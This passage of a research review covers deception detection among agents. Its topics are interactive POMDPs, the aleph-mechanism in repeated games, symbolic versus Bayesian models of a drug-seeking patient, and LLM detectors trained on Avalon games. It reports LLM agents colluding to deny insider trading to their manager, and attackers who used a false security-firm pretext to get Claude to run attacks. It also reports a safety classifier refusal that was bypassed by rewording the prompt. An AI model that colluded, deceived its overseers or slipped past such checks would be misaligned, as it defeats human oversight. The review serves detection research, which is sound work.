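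No agent stands out if all of them join the conspiracy. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes three agents, all running on the language model Gemma-3-27B, that made a trade based on inside information. When their manager asked whether they had known about the merger in advance, they privately agreed to deny it, and each sent a matching account that attributed the trade to public analysis. A detector that compared only these three answers would have found no disagreement.

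Agreement can be suspicious if it is closer than the agents' knowledge would explain. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) cites a 1997 method by Wollack for detecting suspicious matches between examinees' answers. That paper and *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) compare language-model agents' internal activations instead of their answers.

A buyer can also check each agent's claims against what the buyer later finds out. Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, study agents that rate one another by combining testimony from several witnesses, some of whom lie. They use a weighted-majority method, in which a witness loses influence when its testimony proves wrong. If B and C say a damaged car is in good condition and the buyer's mechanic then finds the damage, both lose influence, even though their answers matched.

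## Detecting deception over repeated interaction

A buyer that deals repeatedly with the same seller can judge it without comparing it to many similar agents. The buyer can work out how several kinds of seller would behave and see over time which kind this one resembles. But a seller that knows this can imitate a kind that the buyer treats leniently.

### Probabilities over the world and the other agent

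A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes one agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) builds on the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. In an interactive POMDP, the agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a state and a model of the other agent. This model covers what the other agent believes, wants, perceives and can do, and may include the other agent's own model of the first agent.

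Let s be the state, m the model of the other agent, a the other agent's action and o what the first agent observes. A prime marks the values after the action. Leaving out the first agent's own action, the update is

$$b'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s,\,m} b(s, m) \sum_a P(a \mid m)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(o \mid s', a)\, P(m' \mid m, a, s')$$

The agent starts with the old probability of each combination of state and model. It multiplies this by the chance that the other agent, as modelled, would act this way, that the world would then change to the new state, that the observation would follow, and that the other agent would revise its beliefs to match the new model. It then adds the products for all routes to the same new combination and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

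The nesting has to stop somewhere, or the calculation would never finish. An agent can therefore model others only as shallower reasoners than itself.

### Weighing a message that may be insincere

Gmytrasiewicz extends this framework to messages. Suppose your friend Joe says that it is 45°F in Palo Alto, when you expected about 60. His weather app may be set to Chicago, or he may be playing a prank. If he then puts on shorts, he probably doesn't believe what he said. The update has one term for how well informed the speaker is and another for how likely a speaker with given beliefs is to send this message, so the listener can distinguish an honest error from a lie. Gmytrasiewicz derives the second term from the speaker's interests, assuming that speakers are more likely to send messages that benefit them more.

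His worked example has two agents facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Listening identifies the tiger's side with 60% accuracy. An agent that hears two growls from the left assigns a probability of 0.69 to the tiger being on the left. Its partner then reports that it assigned 0.6 to the left after hearing its own first growl. If the partner is certainly sincere, the agent's probability rises to 0.77, as it would after a third growl. The agent has inferred what its partner heard, which also keeps it from counting the same growl twice when it receives later messages.

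In this game both agents gain by opening the right door together, so neither has a reason to lie. Gmytrasiewicz only sketches what happens if the partner might be a foe, but the case where a foe always reports the opposite of what it heard is easy to calculate.

| Chance beforehand that the partner is a foe | Probability of "left" after the message | Chance afterwards that the partner is a foe |
|---|---|---|
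| 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

If the sender is as likely to lie as to tell the truth, the message gives no information, and the agent's probability stays at 0.69. The sceptical buyer of the BMW believed the opposite of any answer it trusted at less than 0.75. In this case, even if the agent is certain that the sender is lying, the probability only falls to 0.60, because the liar might have misheard the growl.

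A single message is also weak evidence about the partner. If it had pointed to the right-hand door, a suspicion of 0.2 would have risen only to 0.23. Even if the agents learned the truth after every message, suspicion of a real foe would take about fifty messages on average to rise from 0.2 to 0.95, because an honest partner is wrong 40% of the time.

Gmytrasiewicz left a "Bayesian lie detector" to future work, and Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) returned to sincerity and deception in *Telling Friend from Foe*. At the bottom of the hierarchy, an agent with no model of the speaker took messages literally and mixed them into its beliefs by a fixed formula. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (2023) replaces that formula with an approximate Bayesian update.

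### Posing as a random partner

A deceiver that reasons more deeply than the target's models allow for can exploit this kind of inference. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

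The receiver knows of three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two try to keep as much as possible but raise their offers when rejected, up to a limit that leaves one type with 0.1 of the unit and the other with 0.5. None of them models the receiver's beliefs. A receiver that recognises a sender with a limit rejects low offers to get higher ones. Rejection has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

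A deeper sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two senders with limits would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender makes every possible offer with the same probability, so any run of offers is possible.

Bayes' rule only compares the models the receiver has, so it does not protect a receiver whose models are all wrong. Suppose the receiver has two models, and the observed offers have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. If the receiver started with even odds, it is now 99.9% sure of the first model, although both explain the offers very poorly.

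In the simulation, the receiver went on favouring the random sender through all twelve rounds. The deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its own limit was 0.1, and 70% more if its limit was 0.5.

### Noticing that no model fits

The remedy is to test whether any model explains the sender well enough. The receiver need not understand what the sender is doing. Alon and colleagues call this the ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), and it works as follows:

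1. For each kind of sender it can model, the receiver simulates 200 histories of the game so far.
2. It compresses each history with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, and does the same with the real offers. Repetitive sequences shrink more. The real sequence passes if its compression falls within the normal range for that kind of sender.
3. It adds up its own winnings and checks that the total also falls within the normal range.
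4. It rules out any kind of sender that fails either check, permanently.
5. If at least one kind is left, it plays as before. If none is left, it switches to a protective policy.

The settings δ (for compression) and ω (for winnings) determine the ranges. A setting of 0.1 cuts off the lowest and highest 10% of simulated results, and 0.3 cuts off 30% at each end, so a higher setting is stricter.

Suppose a sender offers 0.5 and then 0.1 in every later round. The opening offer is too generous for either sender with a limit, so it rules both out and makes the deceiver's pose as a random sender convincing. After three rounds the receiver has 0.7 in total. A random sender would give that little only 9% of the time, so with ω at 0.1 the random model fails too, and the deceiver has no other type of sender to impersonate.

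The receiver has just discovered that it can't predict its opponent, so its protective policy can't depend on doing so. In the ultimatum game, the receiver rejects every offer from then on. Both players lose money as a result, but a sender that foresees this has a reason to behave better. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent instead chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

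### The gains and the cost to honest partners

Alon and colleagues compared this receiver with one that had the same models but no checks. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Deceptive senders still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and give away more to avoid detection.

A fairer split does not necessarily increase the receiver's winnings, because an alarm stops both players from earning. The version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* published in 2026 reports the receiver's average winnings per round across five values of each setting.

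| Sender | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at mild settings, almost nothing at strict ones |
| Deceiver with a limit of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 at the best settings |
| Deceiver with a limit of 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only with both settings at 0.1 |

The random sender is the honest partner in this game, since it isn't pretending to be anything else. With both settings at 0.1, the chance of a false alarm against it stayed just below one half, and at strict settings it approached certainty. False alarms are hard to avoid in this design because a model that fails once is permanently rejected. In any one round, a range that cuts off 10% at each end excludes roughly a fifth of honest totals, and a setting of 0.3 excludes about three-fifths.

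With the checks, the receiver gains at most about 0.1 a round against the deceiver with the lower limit and loses at least about 0.1 a round against a random sender. If it meets only these two kinds of sender, the checks can raise its income only when more than half of its partners are deceivers. The checks are easier to justify if they deter deceivers from playing at all, and the deceiver with the higher limit did mostly avoid the game unless the settings were mild.

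A designer could probably avoid some of the damage by switching off the half of the winnings check that raises an alarm when the receiver has earned too much. *ℵ-IPOMDP* also suggests replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit, so that one odd offer would not end the relationship.

### When a bluffer meets a deeper one

In a second game, the checks protected an agent that was itself deceiving. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random, and only the row player knows which. Each entry is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

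| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In each of twelve rounds, the players choose at the same time, and they see their winnings only at the end. A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays top in table 1 and bottom in table 2. A column player that knows this can tell from the row player's choice which table is in use and pick the column where it loses nothing.

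Suppose the real table is table 1. A row player that models the column player plays bottom first. The column player infers table 2, chooses left, and loses 4. In the simulations, the gap between the two players averaged 7 points.

A column player one level deeper expects the bluff. It chooses right while the row player is still playing bottom, and wins 2 each time. The row player has no model of an opponent that expects the bluff, so it attributes these choices to noise and keeps losing. With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player notices that the column player chooses right far too often for any opponent it can model. It then switches to top, where the worst it can get is 0. The column player's best reply is middle, which gives both players 0.

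The alarm therefore means that the opponent lies outside the agent's models, which can happen without deception. Here the column player had merely refused to be fooled. An honest seller could also set it off by having unusual tastes or being more generous than any seller the buyer had imagined. Alon and colleagues assume that the models lack only depth, and they acknowledge that ordinary modelling errors could cause an overreaction.

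### Does deeper reasoning pay?

Each player in this game does better by reasoning one level deeper than its opponent, which gives the opponent a reason to go deeper still. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) reports the same escalation in simulated societies.

Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2026 summary of his research, describes a buyer-seller model in which a seller that expects false signals learns to ignore the buyer's behaviour. The seller is then harder to fool, but it also learns little from honest buyers. In other games, agents with high levels of theory of mind saw through bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour.

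An extra level of reasoning helps against an opponent exactly one level down, but it can hurt against a simpler one. Suppose the real payoff table is table 2 and a simple row player honestly plays bottom. The deeper column player takes this for a bluff, infers table 1 and chooses right, so it loses 2 a round. The shallower column player would have believed the signal, chosen left and lost nothing.

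The two findings are compatible, because competition can push agents towards a depth of modelling that leaves them worse off with honest partners. An agent could guard against this by keeping models of every shallower level, as Gmytrasiewicz allows, instead of assuming that every other agent is exactly one level below it.

Deep nesting also takes a lot of computation, as it did for the nested symbolic models in the Werewolf game. With $M$ candidate models of the other agent and $l$ levels, the agent has to solve about $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. Ten models and three levels make a thousand, each hard to solve. No general algorithm can find the exact answer when the planning horizon is unlimited. The ℵ-mechanism avoids the extra level and needs only simulated histories from models the agent already has.

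### A deceiver that stays within range

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the checks work and can predict exactly when they will raise an alarm. A patient deceiver can therefore take as much as the range allows. With ω at 0.1, a sender posing as random for all twelve rounds must give about 4.6 units in total. One offer of 0.5 and eleven of 0.1 would total much less, at 1.6, while a truly random sender gives 6 on average. In the simulations, the deceiver with the lower limit posed as random for a while, then made the low offers that ended the game.

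A small shortfall per round is easier to detect over a long relationship, because random variation averages out. The largest shortfall that stays within the normal range is about 0.12 a round over twelve rounds, but only 0.04 over a hundred. However, each extra round also gives an honest partner another chance to stray outside the range. If all agents behave more erratically, the normal ranges widen and deceivers can fall further short without being detected.

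Nobody can tune the settings on examples of the deceiver, because the receiver is assumed to be unable to model it. The receiver can only simulate the partners it knows and choose settings with which it rarely accuses them. The best settings also differed for each of the three senders, so to choose well, a receiver would need to know which sender it was facing.

Later work studies both the deceiver and the detector. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers a deceiver that must repeatedly hide its destination from an observer that learns. *Should I Trust You* uses rewards to detect deception between people playing the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. Its program extracts the deal a message proposes and estimates its value to each side, which helps it spot offers that are too good to be true. By combining these estimates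 with clues from the wording, the program detected lies with high precision, whereas a language model used for comparison flagged many truthful messages as lies.

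## Choosing between symbolic models and belief networks

In the symbolic model, the physician notices a contradiction in her patient's story about Vicodin and concludes that he is seeking drugs, but she cannot estimate how likely she is to be wrong. Modelling the same conversation as a belief network would give her that estimate, but it would lose much of her reasoning about what the patient wants her to think.

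### The Vicodin patient as a belief network

The network has one cause, "the patient is seeking drugs", with arrows to two observations: he claims to be allergic to Tylenol, and he asks for Vicodin by name. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 5% of patients are seeking drugs.

| What the patient says | Chance if seeking drugs | Chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| He is allergic to Tylenol | 0.30 | 0.03 |
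| He wants Vicodin | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The allergy claim is 10 times likelier from a drug seeker, and the request is 12 times likelier. If the two are independent once we know the patient's motive, we can multiply both ratios by the prior odds:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 10 \times 12 \approx 6.3$$

Odds of 6.3 correspond to a probability of 0.86. Among 10,000 patients, about 90 drug seekers and 14 others would say both things, so about one accusation in seven would be false.

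Now suppose the hospital is in a town where only 0.5% of patients are seeking drugs. The same words would come from about 9 drug seekers and 15 others, so the probability that the patient is seeking drugs would drop to 0.38. The physician who reasons with rules would find the same contradiction and motive in both hospitals and recommend rehabilitation each time.

### What each version leaves out

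The network contains no knowledge of pharmacology. If the patient had asked for plain oxycodone, a narcotic without acetaminophen, his statements would have been consistent and the rules would not have flagged them. The network would still give 0.86, provided the ratios were the same for that drug. It scores statements by how typical they are of drug seekers, whether or not the story makes sense.

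The rules also carry over more easily to new cases, such as the patient who confused Advil and Motrin. A network needs new numbers for each pair of drugs, or extra nodes for ingredients and effects. Unlike a probability of 0.86, the rules give the physician a record of which beliefs rest on the patient's word, which she needs to decide what to check or ask next.

The network, however, can use a single clue. The allergy claim alone raises the probability of drug-seeking from 0.05 to 0.34, and if the patient gives neither clue, it falls to 0.016. The rules treat a patient with one clue like a patient with none. Bridewell and Isaac do label each stored belief with its "entrenchment", which could record how firmly the physician holds it, but their examples of detecting deception don't use this label.

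### What independence hides

Multiplying 10 by 12 assumes that honest patients who claim the allergy are no more likely than other honest patients to ask for Vicodin. This is doubtful, because someone who sincerely believes that Tylenol gives them a rash has ruled out the physician's first suggestion and has good reason to name the drug that worked last time.

Suppose that honest patients who claim the allergy ask for Vicodin 30% of the time instead of 5%. About 86 honest patients in 10,000 would then make both the claim and the request, alongside the same 90 drug seekers, and the probability of drug-seeking would be 0.51. The request would multiply the odds of drug-seeking by 2 instead of 12. To represent this dependence, the designer can draw an arrow from the allergy claim to the request, which raises the number of probabilities needed for the request from two to four.

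Dependence can also make the two lines together stronger evidence than the simple network allows, for example if drug seekers learn them together as a script. Choosing the right correction requires counting how often the clues occur together in each group.

### What emergency departments have found

Grover, Elder and colleagues (2012), in *How Frequently are “Classic” Drug-Seeking Behaviors Used by Drug-Seeking Patients*, reviewed 2,486 visits by 178 patients whom a hospital had identified as seeking drugs. The patients asked for a drug by name at only 15.2% of visits, far below the invented 60%. For the ratio of 12 to hold, other patients would have to do so at about 1.3% of visits. Grover and colleagues counted each behaviour separately, so their data can't show whether the behaviours are independent.

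*Characteristics of emergency department "doctor shoppers"*, a 2015 study of 544 visits for headache, back pain or dental pain, provides a comparison group. In 12.3% of these visits, the patient had obtained at least eight prescriptions for controlled drugs from at least eight providers within a year. The odds of this were 3.1 times higher for patients who reported an allergy to a non-narcotic drug, and 2.7 times higher for those who asked for a drug by name.

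Multiplying these ratios gives about 8 for patients who show both signs compared with patients who show neither. Even if we start from the study's base rate of 12.3%, the two signs would raise the probability to at most 0.54. The invented example therefore greatly overstates how much can be learned from these two remarks.

Physicians' overall impressions are also weak evidence. According to *Clinician impression versus prescription drug monitoring program criteria*, physicians suspected 63.2% of the patients whose prescription records indicated drug-seeking, and cleared 72.7% of the others. Only 41.2% of their suspicions were correct. These figures imply that about 23% of the patients met the criteria. If only 5% had, about 11% of the suspicions would have been correct with the same error rates.

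After seeing the records, the physicians changed their prescribing plans in 9.5% of cases. In 6.5% they decided to give an opioid they had not planned to give, and in 3.0% they decided to withhold one. A detector that uses outside evidence can clear honest people as well as catch liars.

None of these studies measured lying. Grover and colleagues point out that no test can establish why a patient wants a drug, and that people whose pain has been undertreated behave much like people with an addiction. A network trained on such records would learn to predict a pattern of prescriptions. To infer deception, it would also need nodes for what the patient believes and intends, but the records contain no data on either.

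### What a designer needs

| Need | Symbolic model | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Nested beliefs | A layer or an operator for each level | Extra nodes, or a separate network for each agent |
| Intention | A goal from which the program can work out the next move | A motive node that makes some messages likelier |
| Degrees of doubt | None, unless the designer adds a ranking or a threshold | A probability for every proposition |
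| Base rates | No place for them | Required, and often guessed |
| Lies and honest errors | Differ in what the speaker believes | Differ in how often each produces the message |
| Data | Detailed rules about the subject, but few past cases | Frequencies from records, or experts' estimates |
| Computing cost | Grows with possible worlds and levels of nesting | Grows with the number of connected causes |
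| Explanation | Steps that a person can follow and dispute | Assumptions that a person can change and recalculate |

The clearest advantage of symbolic models is that they represent nested beliefs compactly. The entry "the patient wants me to believe that he has a headache" takes one line in the physician's stores. Probabilistic models such as interactive POMDPs can nest beliefs too, but every candidate model of the other agent must then contain its own probabilities. Alon and colleagues found that finite nesting leaves an agent open to opponents that reason more deeply, and a symbolic agent that stops at two levels has the same weakness.

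Neither approach has a general way to keep computation manageable. Van Ditmarsch thinks that checking whether a set of sentences in his logic of lying can be true together is probably in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but perhaps only in a very long time. Bridewell and Isaac avoid possible worlds for this reason. In a belief network, a message with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 columns unless the designer assumes the causes combine in some simple way. The Vicodin network is so small that it requires negligible computation.

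A symbolic model defines lies and honest errors exactly, but it can only distinguish them if the speaker's beliefs are supplied as input. A belief network can estimate the probability of each without that input, as the inspectors' network does, but only if the two produce different evidence. If honest patients who misremember an allergy say the same things as liars, and equally often, the network cannot tell them apart.

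The two approaches' explanations are harder to compare. A patient can understand a symbolic model's explanation, such as "You said you can't take Tylenol, and Vicodin contains the same ingredient", and can answer that he didn't know. He would have more trouble answering a probability from a belief network. People in the experiment by Pilditch and colleagues often misjudged which conclusion the evidence supported, so a network's correct result may look wrong to the people who have to check it. But the symbolic explanation leaves out how many honest patients would have said the same thing, whereas a critic of the network can see the ratio of 12 and ask where it came from.

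### The case for modelling minds

Sarkadi argues that researchers should study deception with explicit models of beliefs and goals, because an approach driven by data alone can only analyse behaviour. Deceivers can behave in ways meant to mislead. For example, if someone who secretly hates tea keeps drinking it with a friend, each cup gives the friend more evidence that they like it, unless the friend considers why someone might drink tea they hate.

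A drug seeker can fool the Vicodin network by avoiding the two remarks that arouse suspicion, complaining that over-the-counter drugs don't help, and waiting for the physician to suggest something stronger. The network then lowers its estimated probability of deception to 0.016. A physician who simulated the patient's reasoning might notice that this conversation also leads to a narcotic.

Sarkadi's argument is strong against detectors that look only for statistical patterns in behaviour, but weaker against belief networks, because a designer can include nodes for motives and beliefs. Mouth of Truth, for example, used networks to represent a receiver's mind. Symbolic models have no better access to intentions. Bridewell and Isaac's physician infers the patient's goal from the same request that the network uses. The argument does establish that designers need a theory of how deceivers think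 to choose the model's hidden states, since a record of behaviour won't show which ones to include.

### The case for degrees of suspicion

Physicians rarely reach the firm verdict that the rules produce. In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, 95 physicians considered a patient with sciatica who asked for oxycodone, and 52 of them brought up drug-seeking. Only two decided it was the most likely explanation. Of the other 50, who were unsure or thought it unlikely, 37 prescribed a narcotic. Some wanted more information first, and others gave the patient the benefit of the doubt.

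A program that stores either "drug-seeking" or nothing cannot represent those 50 physicians. Thresholds like those of the sceptical and credulous car buyers don't help much, because the program discards the number after comparing it with the threshold, so later clues can't add to it. A program that stores probabilities can accumulate weak evidence and keep several explanations open until further evidence distinguishes them.

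The figure of 0.86 looks more exact than it is. If the physician knows only that between 0.5% and 5% of her patients are seeking drugs, she can say only that the answer lies between 0.38 and 0.86. Researchers call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves second-order uncertainty, and one way to represent it is to keep a set of probability distributions instead of choosing one. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that nobody has yet used second-order uncertainty in modelling theory of mind. This gap is important for modelling deception because the base rate is so often a guess.

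### Combining rules with probabilities

The simplest hybrid keeps an agent program's rules and attaches a number to each entry in its model of another agent. Researchers have done this in Jason, the language of the BMW dealer. When a seller says "No accidents", the buyer records that the seller believes it, with a value equal to the buyer's trust in the seller, for example 0.8. To calculate its certainty, the buyer averages the values recorded for that claim and adds 0.1 for each time the seller has made it, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, one statement gives a certainty of 0.9, and two give 1.

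Becoming more certain of a claim when it is repeated works well enough among colleagues, who repeat things to make sure they have been received. It is dangerous with a liar, because saying "No accidents" twice makes the buyer certain that the seller is sincere. Under Bayes' rule, the repetition would be no evidence of sincerity if liars repeated themselves as often as honest sellers. Attaching probabilities to a symbolic program therefore doesn't make it reason correctly about evidence. In *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, da Silva, Rocha and colleagues (2024) aim for a more robust model of another agent by drawing on several lines of evidence. That should help against a liar, as long as the evidence doesn't all come from the same seller.

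Another hybrid puts probabilities into the conditions for acting. Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian show in *Probabilistic Agent Programs* how to build rules on top of existing software so that an agent can act when it is unsure of the state of the world. The physician's program could, for instance, consult the prescription record whenever the probability of drug-seeking exceeded 0.2, and still use its rules about ingredients and motives to choose what to ask.

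Probabilistic epistemic logic goes further and allows probabilities inside the logical sentences. Fagin and Halpern proposed the best-known version, whose formulas can add up and compare an agent's probabilities, as *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) describes. A buyer that thinks the seller is at least twice as likely to disbelieve p as to believe it could store

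$$P_b(B_s \neg p) \ge 2\,P_b(B_s p).$$

Pacuit and Sack explain in *Reasoning with Probabilities* that proofs in a probabilistic logic can imitate an algorithm that checks whether a set of inequalities has a solution. If a buyer assigned a probability of 0.8 to "the seller believes the car crashed" and 0.3 to "the seller believes it did not", the inequalities would have no solution, because a consistent seller can't believe both and the probabilities add up to more than 1.

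Combining the two also complicates the definition of a lie, because the designer must choose how probable a claim has to be to count as a belief. Suppose a seller is 99% sure that the car crashed and says "No accidents". If belief requires a probability of 1, the seller believes neither the claim nor its negation, so the formula of Sakama and colleagues classifies the statement as bullshit, although most buyers would call it a lie. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 fixes that case but violates axiom K. A seller that is 80% sure of each of two independent facts would believe each one but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 64%.

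Bayesian knowledge bases, which Eugene Santos helped to develop, use if-then rules, each with a probability. A designer can write "if the patient is seeking drugs, he asks for Vicodin with probability 0.6" without filling in a table for every combination of causes. This suits subjects where experts know some connections well and others hardly at all. However, the rules may not account for every possibility, so the program can compare its explanations but may not be able to give any of them an absolute probability.

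Some hybrids leave out false beliefs, which a theory of deception needs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) interprets ordinary sentences about what someone believes by inferring which beliefs and goals would explain that person's actions. Its model allows the observer to be uncertain but treats the other person's beliefs as knowledge, so it cannot represent someone who is honestly mistaken or has been deceived.

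Language models may reduce the work of building hybrids. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that explicit models of other agents have required a lot of engineering. They suggest that a language model propose interpretations of a conversation, while a separate, structured model records the evidence for each one, its uncertainty and how it has changed. People could then inspect that record for inconsistencies. But Mirsky and colleagues warn that the proposals still need checking. For example, if the language model misclassifies "Tylenol makes me sleepy" as a report of an allergy, the rules will find a contradiction that isn't in the patient's statements.

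### Which to choose

No published experiment appears to have compared a symbolic detector with a belief network on the same cases. Bridewell and Isaac present their physician only in worked examples, and Pilditch and colleagues compared their network with people. A fair test would give both detectors the same conversations, in which the truth is known and the false statements include many honest mistakes as well as lies. It would count false alarms as well as missed lies. Until someone runs such a test, the choice depends on the task.

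A symbolic model is reasonable when the subject has firm rules, past cases are scarce, and the agent must use its theory of the other's mind, for example to plan a question that a liar would answer differently from an honest speaker. It also works well when a person reviews each accusation, because the reviewer can reject a bad step in the reasoning. It is a poor choice for screening large numbers of mostly honest speakers, because it cannot take into account that most of them are honest.

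Belief networks, unlike symbolic models, suit problems where many similar cases have known outcomes, the designer understands how the sources of the reports are linked, and one or two levels of belief are enough. If the base rate is a guess, the designer should calculate the result for the lowest and highest plausible values, and withhold a verdict if the two results would lead to different actions.

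A hybrid is worth the extra work when the agent needs to follow a conversation and has records it can use to set its probabilities. Both conditions hold in an emergency department. The physician's program could use rules to identify that Tylenol and Vicodin share an ingredient and to ask whether the patient knows this. It could then use a network to calculate how much his answer and prescription record should change the estimated probability that he is being deceptive.

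## Detecting deception among language-model agents

A language-model agent, whose decisions and messages come from a large language model, has neither the labelled belief stores of the Vicodin physician nor the probability tables of the network for the two inspectors. Nobody can look up in its billions of numerical weights whether it believes that a car crashed. Its messages are free text, so a detector first has to work out what a message asserts.

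One model can also play the deceiver or the detector, depending on its prompt. Mouth of Truth assumed that the receiver reasons exactly like the sender, which was a rough guess. The guess is nearly right if both agents run on the same language model, and a deceiver can then test a lie on a copy of its target.

People can also deceive these agents. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 case in which attackers told Anthropic's model Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then carried out their attacks.

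### Games with hidden roles

To score a detector, researchers need to know who is deceiving whom. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us provide this information by secretly assigning a few players to a hostile side that wins by staying undiscovered. The roles give those players a motive to deceive, and the experimenter can log every message and vote.

A player's role does not determine whether a particular statement is a lie, though. A werewolf can tell the truth most of the time, and an innocent player can lie or make a mistake. Finding the werewolf is therefore a different task from recognising a lie, and the studies below differ in which one they measure.

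### 250 games of Avalon

Saad and colleagues simplified Avalon to five players, three Good and two Evil. The Evil players know each other, while each Good player knows only which side they themselves are on. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a quest, and everyone votes on it. Each team member then secretly plays a pass or fail card. One fail card ruins the quest, and only Evil players may play one. The players then discuss the result. The side that wins three quests wins the game.

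One Good player is the Investigator, who speaks last and tries to name both Evil players. The corpus has 250 games with 1,000 rounds, and five utterances per round make 5,000. Each utterance by the other four players follows one of 37 tactics, which Saad and colleagues arrange by how the statement relates to the truth and what social goal it serves. Some examples:

| Relation to the truth | Only Good players use it | Either side may use it | Only Evil players use it |
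|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Evidence sharing | Self-justification | Truthful misdirection |
| Framing | Pragmatic silence | Half-truths | Cherry-picking |
| Careless about truth | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Bullshitting |
| Counterfactual | Honest mistake | Deflection | Hard lying |

For each round there is also a record of the Investigator's reasoning. It contains, for every other player:

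1. the best case that the player is Good and the best case that they are Evil,
2. a suspicion level, from minimal to extreme,
3. what the player believes, and
4. if suspicion is strong or extreme, what the player wants the Investigator to believe.

The record ends with the Investigator's remark to the group and a list of suspects. In one game, a two-person quest fails and a Good player accuses one of the two, who deflects. The Investigator strongly suspects the accused player and infers that the player expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

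A program fixed the roles, teams and quest results, and then GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a version of the dialogue. GPT-5.4 wrote two candidate reasoning records per round without seeing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them. The chosen records name exactly the two Evil players at the end of 233 games. Quest results alone identify the pair in only 12 games, and guessing among the pairs consistent with those results would succeed in about 81, so the discussions and votes contain a lot of evidence about who is Evil.

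Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the roles and used them to break ties, which might have made the records look better than the reasoning justified. But two people who could not see the roles picked the same record as the model, one in 96 of 100 pairs and the other in 97.

### Training a small detector

Saad and colleagues used 225 of the games to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and kept 25 for testing. The model first learned to imitate the reasoning records. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. One variant of the detector learned only the records, and another also learned to name each player's tactic.

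The first set of rewards encouraged false alarms. One reward gave credit for rating Evil players as highly suspicious but had no penalty for rating Good players the same way. Another gave partial credit for a list of suspects that included extra names. The records-only detector learned to accuse about three of the four other players in each round. The revised rewards required the detector to judge each player correctly as Good or Evil, and to rate Evil players as more suspicious than Good ones. This raised the share of games in which the records-only detector named exactly the right pair from 33% to 64%. For the variant that also learned tactics, the share rose from 48% to 72%.

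Besides this exact match, Saad and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of accused players who are Evil) and recall (the share of Evil players whom the detector accuses).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 gives credit for finding one of the two deceivers, but it can also reward accusing everyone. A detector that accuses all four candidates has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it never singles out the two deceivers.

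| Detector | Exactly the right pair, of 25 games | F1 at the end of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 | 0.72 |
| Accuse all four candidates | 0 | 0.67 |
| Accuse two at random | About 4 | 0.50 |

Matching Claude Opus 5.5 here is impressive for such a small model, but the order of the top few rows is uncertain. A score of 18 in 25 games is compatible with a true success rate between about 52% and 86%. Saad and colleagues also trained the best detector only once. They trained the records-only version three times with the same rewards, and it scored between 60% and 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the games because Anthropic's system classified the request as an attempt to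 extract the model's reasoning. It answered every round after the researchers reworded the prompt.

### What the detector may have learned

The larger models had no prior exposure to these games, while the detector was trained on 225 from the same source, so some of what it learned may be specific to that source. About 86% of the utterances follow a tactic that only one side may use, so a detector that recognises the tactic can usually identify the speaker's role. Tactics are a much weaker clue outside the corpus, because real liars also share evidence and honest people also cherry-pick.

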